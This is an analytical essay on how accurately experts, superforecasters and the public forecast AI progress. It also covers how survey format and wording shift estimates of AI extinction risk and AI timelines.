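Other forecasters had underestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark before the XPT's participants did. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, including some by generalists on the forecasting platform Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the true scores fell in "the far right tail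 of their predicted distributions".

The result fell in the tail of the forecasts in Steinhardt's exercise because the forecasters' central estimates were too low and their ranges were too narrow. Forecasters who don't know how fast a new technology will improve can account for that by giving a wide range, but these forecasters didn't make theirs wide enough. The XPT began the following year, and its participants also underestimated progress on MATH.

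Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analyzed forecasts from a tournament with cash prizes on Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users are volunteers. The users underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in measures based on the number of research publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

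If this pattern is general, forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores without being too pessimistic about AI overall. A single new model can make a benchmark score jump, but businesses and their customers take longer to change what they do, and data centres take years to build. This matters for interpreting the gap between the public and the experts in LEAP, because many of its questions are about how widely people will use AI. A low forecast of driverless taxi trips could prove accurate even if forecasters keep underestimating benchmark scores.

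The XPT participants expected slow growth in spending on AI as well as in its abilities, whereas the Metaculus users had tended to overestimate computing power. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest training runs, in which developers build a model by processing enormous amounts of data, would grow by between 34% and 91% a year. The superforecasters forecast 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, so the difference does not prove that the XPT participants were wrong.

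Metaculus has also studied all the AI questions on its site. Critics had claimed that its users' forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were close to chance. Metaculus replied that the combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines and were better still on questions about quantities. Its Brier score for the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever gave probabilities of 71% or 29% would average about the same score. Metaculus was defending its own product, but both sides can accept the figure, which describes forecasts that contained some information but left a lot of doubt. According to the Open Philanthropy analysis, the site's users did worse on AI questions than on its questions overall.

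Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. AI Digest, a website about AI for general readers, asked people in a survey to predict how far AI would progress by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the only large error seems to have been on Cybench, a set of computer-hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

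A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and their explanations suggest two errors. Some wrote that the exercises were hard but did not extend the existing trend in scores, which one of FRI's mechanical rules would have done. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a system that is good at hacking attracts attention from critics and regulators. This second error was about what companies would publish more than how capable AI would become, and many other questions about AI also depend on what companies publish.

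The survey is mildly encouraging about the accuracy of one-year forecasts. It is weak evidence about the general public, since people who volunteer for a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the subject closely. It is also weak evidence about longer forecasts, because slightly underestimating the yearly rate of progress leads to a much larger error after five years than after one.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

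LEAP tests the public's forecasts more directly, because experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions at the same time. Few of its questions have closed, but AI systems have already exceeded the forecasts on some of them.

The clearest case is the eighth-wave question that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The public's median forecast was 3 hours. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's opening and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

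The question is about the longest time reached by the end of the year, so a later, weaker model can't lower the figure. Unless METR revises its measurements, the public's median will be too low, because the Mythos result has already passed it by six minutes. The experts' median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5 were still possible in May, but an improvement of only 10% on the Mythos result would pass the first and 13% would pass the second. All three groups had expected the record to roughly double over eight months, but they didn't anticipate that it could do so in one step. This question is better evidence of their shared error than of which group forecasts best.

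In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the experts' median forecast for five years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents this as a sign that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

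The way the question resolves makes the forecasting error look somewhat larger than it was. The benchmark's problems change every quarter, and the question counts the best result on any set, so the answer can't now fall below 33% even if later sets are harder and scores drop. According to an unsigned note below FRI's article, the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant solving five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, and taking the best score across several such small sets favors lucky results. A forecaster who correctly judged how good AI would be at programming, but didn't consider how the question would resolve, would therefore have guessed too low.

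The article reports no median forecast for the public, so this case doesn't support any conclusions about them. The superforecasters disagreed widely. A quarter of them predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, so some expected much faster progress than the typical forecast suggests.

Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, reports results on the hardest tier separately from the others. A high score on one tier settles LEAP's forecasting question about FrontierMath only if the question's criteria count that tier.

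### How the public does on general questions

There is better evidence on how well untrained people forecast subjects other than AI. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, introduced ForecastBench, which measures how accurately AI systems predict future events. For comparison, the researchers collected forecasts from members of the public and from superforecasters on 200 questions drawn at random from a set of 1,000. All the questions were about events that had not happened yet, so nobody could look up the answers.

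Half of ForecastBench's questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The public's median forecast initially ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI system. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others.

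AI systems moved above the public in the ForecastBench ranking because the systems improved, not because people became worse at forecasting. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better) and the best AI system had 0.101. The public ranked below that system, so the public's score must have been worse than 0.101. AI systems have since improved further, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. That comparison relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024.

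In ForecastBench, as in the XPT, superforecasters were more accurate than the public, but ForecastBench did not involve a four-month tournament. This makes it less likely that the XPT's long debates were the only reason the public scored poorly there. Superforecasters do seem to be more accurate on everyday questions about prices, politics and statistics.

ForecastBench results may not extend to forecasts of AI progress. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far mostly have the shortest horizons, and that questions based on regular data are overrepresented. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in defending them, but the point is fair. Forecasters predicting next week's share price can look at how much share prices usually move in a week, but they have no equally long record for a technology that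 has just begun to improve quickly. In the XPT, superforecasters did worse than experts at forecasting AI benchmarks.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about long-run risk?

In the XPT, accurate forecasters were about as worried about long-run risks as inaccurate ones. FRI illustrated this by sorting the participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and comparing the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100.

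There were two good reasons to expect people's accuracy on short-term questions to be related to their views about long-term AI risk. First, some forecasting habits should help over any time horizon. A person who checks how often similar things have happened, reads questions carefully and admits what she doesn't know will probably make fewer mistakes about both 2024 and 2100. Second, views about the danger depend partly on views about how soon AI will become very capable, and someone who was surprised by the Olympiad result ought to expect such AI sooner than she did before.

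A simple case shows the size of the second effect. Before July 2025, an outsider might have thought that the experts and the superforecasters were equally likely to have the better understanding of AI progress. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outsider treats the two forecasts as rival theories, she should now be about 79% confident that the experts have the better understanding.

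But her confidence is about the speed of progress, and she can't apply it directly to the risk of extinction. She would also need a view on whether people can control very capable systems, whether governments would step in after a smaller disaster, and whether an AI system that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Mathematics results have little bearing on these questions. A person can consistently expect rapid progress with little risk of extinction, or slow progress with a high risk.

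The XPT's data may also have been too noisy to show a real relationship between accuracy and opinions about extinction. With only 38 questions, a participant's accuracy depends heavily on luck, which is unrelated to those opinions. This random error pulls the observed correlation towards zero. Under the usual formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the accuracy measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill.

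Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is −0.3, meaning better forecasters worry somewhat less, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores. A study like the XPT, with 169 participants, would then find a correlation of about −0.15. That is almost exactly the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant in a sample of that size, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time. The one-quarter figure is invented, and the real one could be higher. Still, correlations near zero are almost as consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction as with no relationship.

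The participants were also a select group with a narrow spread of ability, and small differences in skill predict little. In principle, a sample that included the public would have a much wider spread. The weak correlations that Murphy and colleagues found in LEAP's public panel don't settle whether skill would predict more in such a sample, because they concerned forecasts of AI progress, not of danger.

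The choice of questions also matters because most of the 38 were not about AI, and many rewarded people who expected things to stay as they were. A participant who doubts every dramatic claim would have scored well on the unlikely events and badly on the AI benchmarks. Her average score would therefore be little evidence of whether she was right to doubt claims of severe AI risk. A more relevant comparison would be between accuracy on the AI questions alone and beliefs about AI risk, but FRI's summary does not report it. Even that comparison would depend on a few results that all moved in the same direction.

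More short-range questions would make measures of forecasting accuracy less noisy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones between 6 and 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. LEAP is already building such a record, and FRI plans to look at what its most accurate panellists believe about other topics.

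One of the XPT's questions for 2030 will also test the dispute more directly. Participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on the dangers of AI, will affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, where lower is better, and it will be much harder to argue that the superforecasters' doubts about AI were sound. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score 0.0001 and the experts 0.008, which is only slightly worse.

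## How the format of a probability changes estimates of AI risk

The public's estimates of the risk of human extinction depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In the XPT's public survey, graduates put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 2% when FRI asked for a percentage. When FRI asked the same sample in another way, the median answer was 1 in 30 million. Nobody will be able to score such forecasts in time to use them, so anyone who cites one has to trust the number itself.

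### One sample, two sets of answers

FRI recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a platform for paid survey-takers, and asked them to estimate some of the tournament's risks as percentages. Their median forecasts were a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said these answers fell so neatly between the superforecasters' and the experts' that he wondered whether FRI could have skipped the tournament and asked random people online.

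FRI then ran a follow-up survey with the same sample. Respondents first saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median forecast for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
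|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the second survey, the typical graduate thought human extinction this century was less likely than a given baby becoming president. A change of opinion between the surveys could hardly explain such a large difference in the answers, so almost all of it must come from how FRI asked the question.

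In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. That difference would matter to anyone weighing the cost of a safety measure.

### Why the answers fell

Between the surveys, FRI changed both the answer format and the examples that came before the answer. Either change could have lowered the estimates.

People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in exam marks, discounts and election forecasts. Someone who thinks that AI could conceivably kill everyone but almost certainly won't may enter 1% or 2%, rather than something like 0.001%, because those are the smallest numbers that come to mind. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of how loosely people use percentages. She told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI, and then put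 the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

People also overestimate small shares when they give them as percentages. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, discusses YouGov data on how large people think various groups are. The median estimate was 24% for gay and lesbian people and 28% for atheists, though each group made up 3% of the population.

A rough calculation shows how much the overstatement of small percentages might explain. A share of 3% means odds of about 1 to 32, and an answer of 24% means odds of about 1 to 3.2, which is close to the cube root. If people distort small probabilities in the same way, a graduate who says 2%, or 1 to 49, believes the odds are closer to 1 to 49³, or about 1 in 118,000. Applying a rule about shares of a population to a unique future event is speculative. Even this generous correction leaves an estimate about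 250 times as high as 1 in 30 million, so overstatement is probably not the whole explanation.

Even in the percentage format, at least half of the graduates gave a very low figure when the date was close. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

The "1 in X" format may itself lower answers. People often see it used for lotteries and freak accidents, where X is large. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a "1 in 20" chance as riskier than a "5%" chance, though the two are equal. Respondents who want to convey a small rist might therefore give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format than they would as a percentage. However, this evidence is about how people react to numbers they read, and they may respond differently when they have to produce a number.

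The examples could have lowered the answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Respondents had just read several tiny probabilities in the examples about lightning and presidents. FRI partly tested this by running another version without the lowest examples, and several respondents picked the lowest probability left on the list. Karger thought these people may have had very poor judgement of small probabilities, or may have been using the bottom of the list to say that the risk was very low, whatever the number there.

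The examples may also have taught people what their first answers meant. A graduate who typed 2% without thinking might see that this is 6,000 times the lifetime risk of dying from lightning and decide that she had never meant anything so high. Her second answer would then be closer to her real opinion, though not necessarily more accurate.

### How to separate the two causes

FRI changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so its surveys can't show how much each affected the estimates. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning new respondents to six groups. Half the groups would answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". Within each half, one group would see no examples, one would see only common events, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6), and one would see a list that also included very rare events. Any examples would be in the same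 format as the group's answers. The table shows where FRI's two medians for AI-caused extinction fit in this design.

| | No examples | Common events only | Common and very rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | – | – |
| "1 in X" | – | – | 1 in 30 million |

Suppose the "1 in X" group without examples gave a median of 1 in 5,000. Changing the format would then have lowered the estimate from 2% by a factor of 100, and the examples would have lowered it by a further factor of 6,000. If the two effects are independent, people who see the rare events and answer in percentages should give a median of 1 in 300,000, which is 6,000 times lower than 2%. A very different median would mean that the examples have more effect in one format than in the other. The groups that see only common events would show whether examples lower estimates because they help people think about probability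 or because the numbers are tiny. If the tiny numbers are the cause, a list that stops at 1 in 100 should raise the estimates of people who answer as "1 in X".

New respondents are important because people who have already given a percentage may remember it. Researchers could instead have everyone answer in both formats and vary the order. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used this kind of design in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, in which 1,147 people answered the same forecasting questions in two formats, several surveys apart. The questions were about ordinary quantities, so only the method applies to AI risk.

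By asking only about extinction, researchers could learn how question format changes people's answers, but not which format makes them more accurate. To measure accuracy, they need rare events with known frequencies. Karger suggests asking people for the chance that someone will die from lightning, a bee sting or a falling fridge, and checking which format brings their estimates closest to the recorded rates. Earlier laboratory research offers little help because it typically counts anything below about 20% as rare.

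FRI has begun work of this kind. In September 2024, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, a researcher who works with FRI, on how people forecast events of low and middling probability. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but FRI had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. Even if it does, a format that improves estimates of deaths from bee stings may not improve estimates of extinction from AI, because people can correct the former using records of past deaths, but there are no records of AI causing extinction.

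### Medians, means and answers of zero

When answers are this scattered, the result also depends on how researchers summarise them. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 5.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 0.16%. A journalist could report the same five answers as roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 19 or 1 in 630.

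The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. If the most worried person said 40% instead of 20%, the mean would rise to 9.2%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 0.18%. The geometric mean is much more sensitive than the mean to the lowest answers. If the most sceptical person divided her answer by 1,000, the geometric mean would fall to 0.04%, and the mean would barely change. Neither revision would affect the median.

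The best summary depends on its purpose. A planner who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because that is the probability her view implies. The geometric mean suits someone who treats the answers as rough measurements of one quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. However, it falls to zero if even one person answers 0%, and many people do. The median still works when some answers are zero, and it gives the middle respondent's answer, so it is a reasonable headline figure for a survey.

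A median can change sharply when answers form two clusters. In July 2018, 395 US adults typed their estimates of the chance of human extinction, as percentages, into an online survey. For the next 100 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%. A fifth of the respondents answered exactly 0%, and only 4% answered between 0% and 1%. For the next 50 years, 34% answered 0% and only 5% answered between 0% and 1%. Most of the serious disagreement between superforecasters and experts is within that range.

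Spencer Greenberg's online surveys in 2017 show how much a median can vary between samples. He asked two samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years, with 18 answer options, six of them below 1%. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million, in the other. This could easily happen if the answers formed two clusters. If 98 of 200 people choose a tiny probability and 102 choose 1% or more, the median is at least 1%, but it becomes tiny if a few people in the larger group choose a tiny probability instead.

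The XPT's factor of 600,000 is the ratio of two medians, so the typical graduate need not have lowered her own estimate by nearly that much. Some may have answered 0% in the first survey and 1 in a billion in the second, which is almost no change. Still, a few people making large changes can't explain the whole fall. In the 2018 survey, about 24% of answers to the 100-year question were below 1%. If the XPT's graduates were similar, at least another quarter of them must have moved from 1% or more to 1 in 15 million or less.

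### Comparing the graduates with superforecasters and experts

When the graduates answered in percentages, their estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction were much like those of people who had studied the subject. The table shows each group's median. The experts here are the XPT's AI specialists, and both their forecasts and the superforecasters' are from the end of the tournament.

| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Graduates |
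|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2% |

For 2100, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the graduates' median in percentages was much nearer the experts'. This does not show that ordinary educated people had sensed what the experts know, or that the experts' view is only common sense, because the graduates' median was far lower in the "1 in X" survey. If FRI had run only that survey, the graduates would have looked like extreme sceptics, with a median over 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' and 900,000 times lower than the experts'. That comparison would be unfair, since the other groups answered only in percentages, but the graduates' medians differ too much between formats to show that they agree with the experts.

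The match is more likely to be a coincidence. People who express a small but real chance in whole percentages have only a few numbers to choose from, including 2 and 3. For example, an expert might reach 3% by multiplying estimates for several steps towards disaster, while a graduate might choose 2% because 1% seems too dismissive.

On the XPT's resolved questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found the graduates much less accurate than either group. Their 2% could still be right, but this result gives no reason to count it as independent support for the experts.

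Forecasts also varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Among the 88 superforecasters who gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave probabilities ranging from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty.

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not tested whether experts and superforecasters would also give far lower estimates if shown the ten examples and asked for "1 in X". In a discussion of FRI's announcement of the XPT results, an FRI employee, speaking personally, argued that the effect would probably be weaker. The employee said that most of the experts had formed views on the risks before the tournament, so the question influenced their answers less, and that superforecasters are more fluent in probability than most graduates.

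That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still be large. The new format lowered the graduates' median by a factor of 600,000. If it lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, making the experts' median slightly lower than the superforecasters'. Before they forecast, tournament participants had also read earlier experts' estimates, where these existed, and these could have acted as anchors too. Some were high; one estimate of the total risk of extinction was about 1 in 6.

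A superforecaster's track record can't show whether her estimate of 0.38% is well calibrated, because it takes thousands of forecasts to distinguish a 1 in 300 chance from a 1 in 3,000 chance with any confidence.

### Wording, lists and verbal scales

The words used for extinction seem to matter much less than the format of the answer. The 2018 survey asked some respondents for the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others for the chance that they would "be wiped out", a phrase that suggests violence. The answers did not differ significantly. This comparison would probably have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a small one. If half the sample saw each version, the means for the next 100 years would have had to differ by about 4.5 percentage points to reach significance.

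Pollsters often ask which dangers people have in mind rather than asking for probabilities. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the results to match the adult population. In 2023, YouGov had instead asked the British public to pick up to three causes from a list.

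| Named as a likely cause of extinction | Open question, 2024 | YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war (including other weapons of mass destruction in 2024) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

About twice as many respondents chose AI as a likely cause of extinction when it appeared on a list. The real effect of listing it may be larger, because YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each while nearly everyone in the open survey gave three, which should have lowered AI's share in the YouGov survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that extinction by AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the surveys, but the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns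 on these risks, also found low figures when it asked an open question, with 7% naming AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

Answers on verbal scales are also hard to compare between polls. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 9% of the population thought this at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll at about the same time found that 17% thought it "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely", for a total of 44%. YouGov set no time limit, so its respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. "Somewhat likely" may also be an easier answer to give than "moderately likely", and it is unclear from the two polls which difference mattered more.

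Respondents may also choose a point on a scale by its position or its label. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and societal responses* (2015), by Randle and Eckersley, surveyed 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries using a scale that paired odds with words. The lowest option, 1 in 100, was labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". A person who thought extinction practically impossible therefore had to choose the same answer as someone who took a 1% risk very seriously. In this survey, 24% of respondents put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own percentages.

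### An invented number or a stable ranking

One explanation for these results is that most people have no probability of extinction in mind until they are asked for one. Of the 395 respondents in 2018, 49 commented, without being asked, that they rarely or never thought about human extinction, and the same may have been true of others. Yet people can evidently feel sure of an estimate they have only just come up with. The respondents' median confidence in their 100-year estimates was 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the most common answer was 100.

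Percentages from different samples are also hard to reconcile. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities found that the median US respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times the chance that the XPT's graduates gave for extinction from all causes combined.

Alternatively, people may have a fairly stable sense of which dangers are greater, and the format may only change the numbers they use to express it. AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids in both British surveys. It also came last when Rethink Priorities asked its US sample to choose the most likely cause of extinction from five named threats, with 4% of the population choosing AI and 42% nuclear war. The ratio between the XPT graduates' medians for AI and for all causes was also similar in both formats. Their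 median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered as "1 in X", even though both medians were more than half a million times lower in the second format.

The graduates' percentages for nuclear war fit this second explanation less well. The graduates gave nuclear war a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as AI, while about ten times as many Americans chose nuclear war as chose AI in the 2023 poll. Rounding could hide a real ranking, since someone who feels the risks are about 2.4% and 1.6% may type 2 for both. The ranking also varies somewhat even among the most popular answers, since climate change came first in the open British survey and nuclear war came first on YouGov's list.

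Researchers could test the two explanations by having the same people rate several dangers in both formats, then checking whether each person ranked them in the same order both times. Group medians can't show this, because their order can stay the same even if individuals' rankings change completely. If each person's rankings matched, a survey could still indicate whether people fear AI more than pandemics, provided everyone answered in the same format. Its probabilities would still be a poor basis for a cost-benefit calculation. They may not even be a good guide to what people want done about the danger. In the 2018 survey, respondents' 100-year estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with how highly they thought the government should prioritise preventing extinction.

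## How the wording of a timeline question changes the answer

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone also depend on how the question is worded, though the best evidence for this comes from AI researchers rather than the public. In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate how likely the event is by a given year. In a fixed-probability question, they estimate the year by which the event reaches a given probability. AI researchers' answers to the two formats have differed by almost two decades, although both formats are about the same belief and should produce matching answers.

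### Two questions about one belief

Suppose Maya is asked when AI will be able to do every kind of work. The table shows what she believes.

| Years from now | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has happened | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

A forecaster whose beliefs follow a single probability curve might answer 25%, 50% and 80% when a fixed-year question asks about 10, 20 and 50 years from now. Using the same curve, she should answer 5, 20 and 90 years when a fixed-probability question asks when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers include the point at 20 years and 50%.

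Suppose a survey respondent is asked when an AI milestone will have a 50% chance of having been reached, and she answers 20 years from now. Asked how likely it is to be reached within 20 years, she says 30%. We can see that her answers contradict each other without knowing anything about AI. Surveys seldom ask the same person both questions, but they can assign people to one or the other at random, which makes the two groups' beliefs similar on average. A large difference between the groups' answers must then come mainly from how the question was asked.

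### What happened when researchers got different forms

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers in this way four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. Half of the respondents got only fixed-year questions and the other half got only fixed-probability questions, usually with the same years and percentages as in Maya's example.

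One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Counting from 2023, the fixed-probability group's 50% date was 17 years away (2040), and the fixed-year group's was 34 years away (2057). The survey's best-known result, a 50% chance by 2047, gives the two forms of the question equal weight and so falls between two quite different answers.

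Fixed-year questions had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives a 2016 example about classifying images. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%, which puts their 50% date six years later.

The cause of this gap is unclear, but some of it may come from people who doubt that the milestone will ever be reached. Such a person can easily answer a fixed-year question, for example by giving a 40% chance that the milestone is reached within 50 years. For a fixed-probability question, she has to name the year by which the milestone is 90% likely, and she may not believe there is one. If she writes "100 years" because it sounds like a long time, her answer will overstate how likely she thinks the milestone is.

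The analysis may also contribute to the difference. A fixed-probability question can ask for the 50% date directly, but with fixed-year questions analysts often have to estimate that date from the answers. If someone's last answer is 40% within 50 years, a curve that assumes the same chance every year reaches 50% after 68 years, while one that levels off at 45% never does. Grace and her co-authors fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may be impossible. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

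Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, and past surveys don't settle the question. By Alexander's count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected six milestones too early and six too late, while those surveyed in 2022 expected none too early and nine too late. A form that produces earlier dates would have looked more accurate in the 2022 survey because the wrong forecasts were all too late.

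### All tasks or all occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks produces an even larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The definitions are otherwise almost the same. In both, unaided machines must do the work better and more cheaply than people, and respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

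| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. If respondents had reasoned this way, their two dates would be nearly the same. The gap between the dates has narrowed in years but grown relative to the time remaining. The occupations date was 2.7 times as far away as the tasks date in 2016 and 4.1 times as far in 2024.

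Something other than the wording of the definitions may have caused the difference. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs could have made full automation seem harder. Only the tasks question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupations" may have made people think of physical work, or of employers actually adopting the machines, despite the instructions. Their survey wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

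The way analysts combine answers also affects the result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour within 100 years. The date usually quoted from the same survey, 2138, was 122 years away.

The 2024 figures are the latest, from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received responses from about 10% of them. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts don't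 account for AI progress in 2025 and 2026. Portfolio gives only dates that combine answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

These surveys make it fairly clear that AI researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to, but not whether to quote 2042 or 2098 as the date they expect. AI Impacts has kept the main questions nearly identical, and between 2022 and 2024 the tasks date moved 18 years earlier and the occupations date 66 years earlier. Even the fixed-year group's answer of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years that both forms together had given in 2022.

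### Why this matters for the public's forecasts

Alexander argues that many specialists don't have views settled enough to withstand a change of wording. A person who has spent years on computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do everything, so she comes up with a date when she takes the survey. Some of the 2022 answers support him. The researchers gave 2027 as the year when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although three judges later agreed that a system had reached that standard in 2019.

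The researchers also seem to have had a sense of how far away a milestone was, more than of its date. Between 2016 and 2022, their predicted dates for 32 milestones moved later by a median of three years. The dates should have stayed the same if the researchers had been estimating dates and had learned nothing that changed their minds, and should have moved six years later if they had simply repeated an answer like "about ten years".

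Members of the public have usually thought about AI timelines even less than researchers have, so the wording could well affect them more. But AI Impacts surveyed only published researchers, so we can't tell from its results the size or even the direction of the effect among the public. For example, if people with no idea answer 50%, a fixed-year question about a near year will produce an early date, whereas fixed-year questions produced later dates among researchers.

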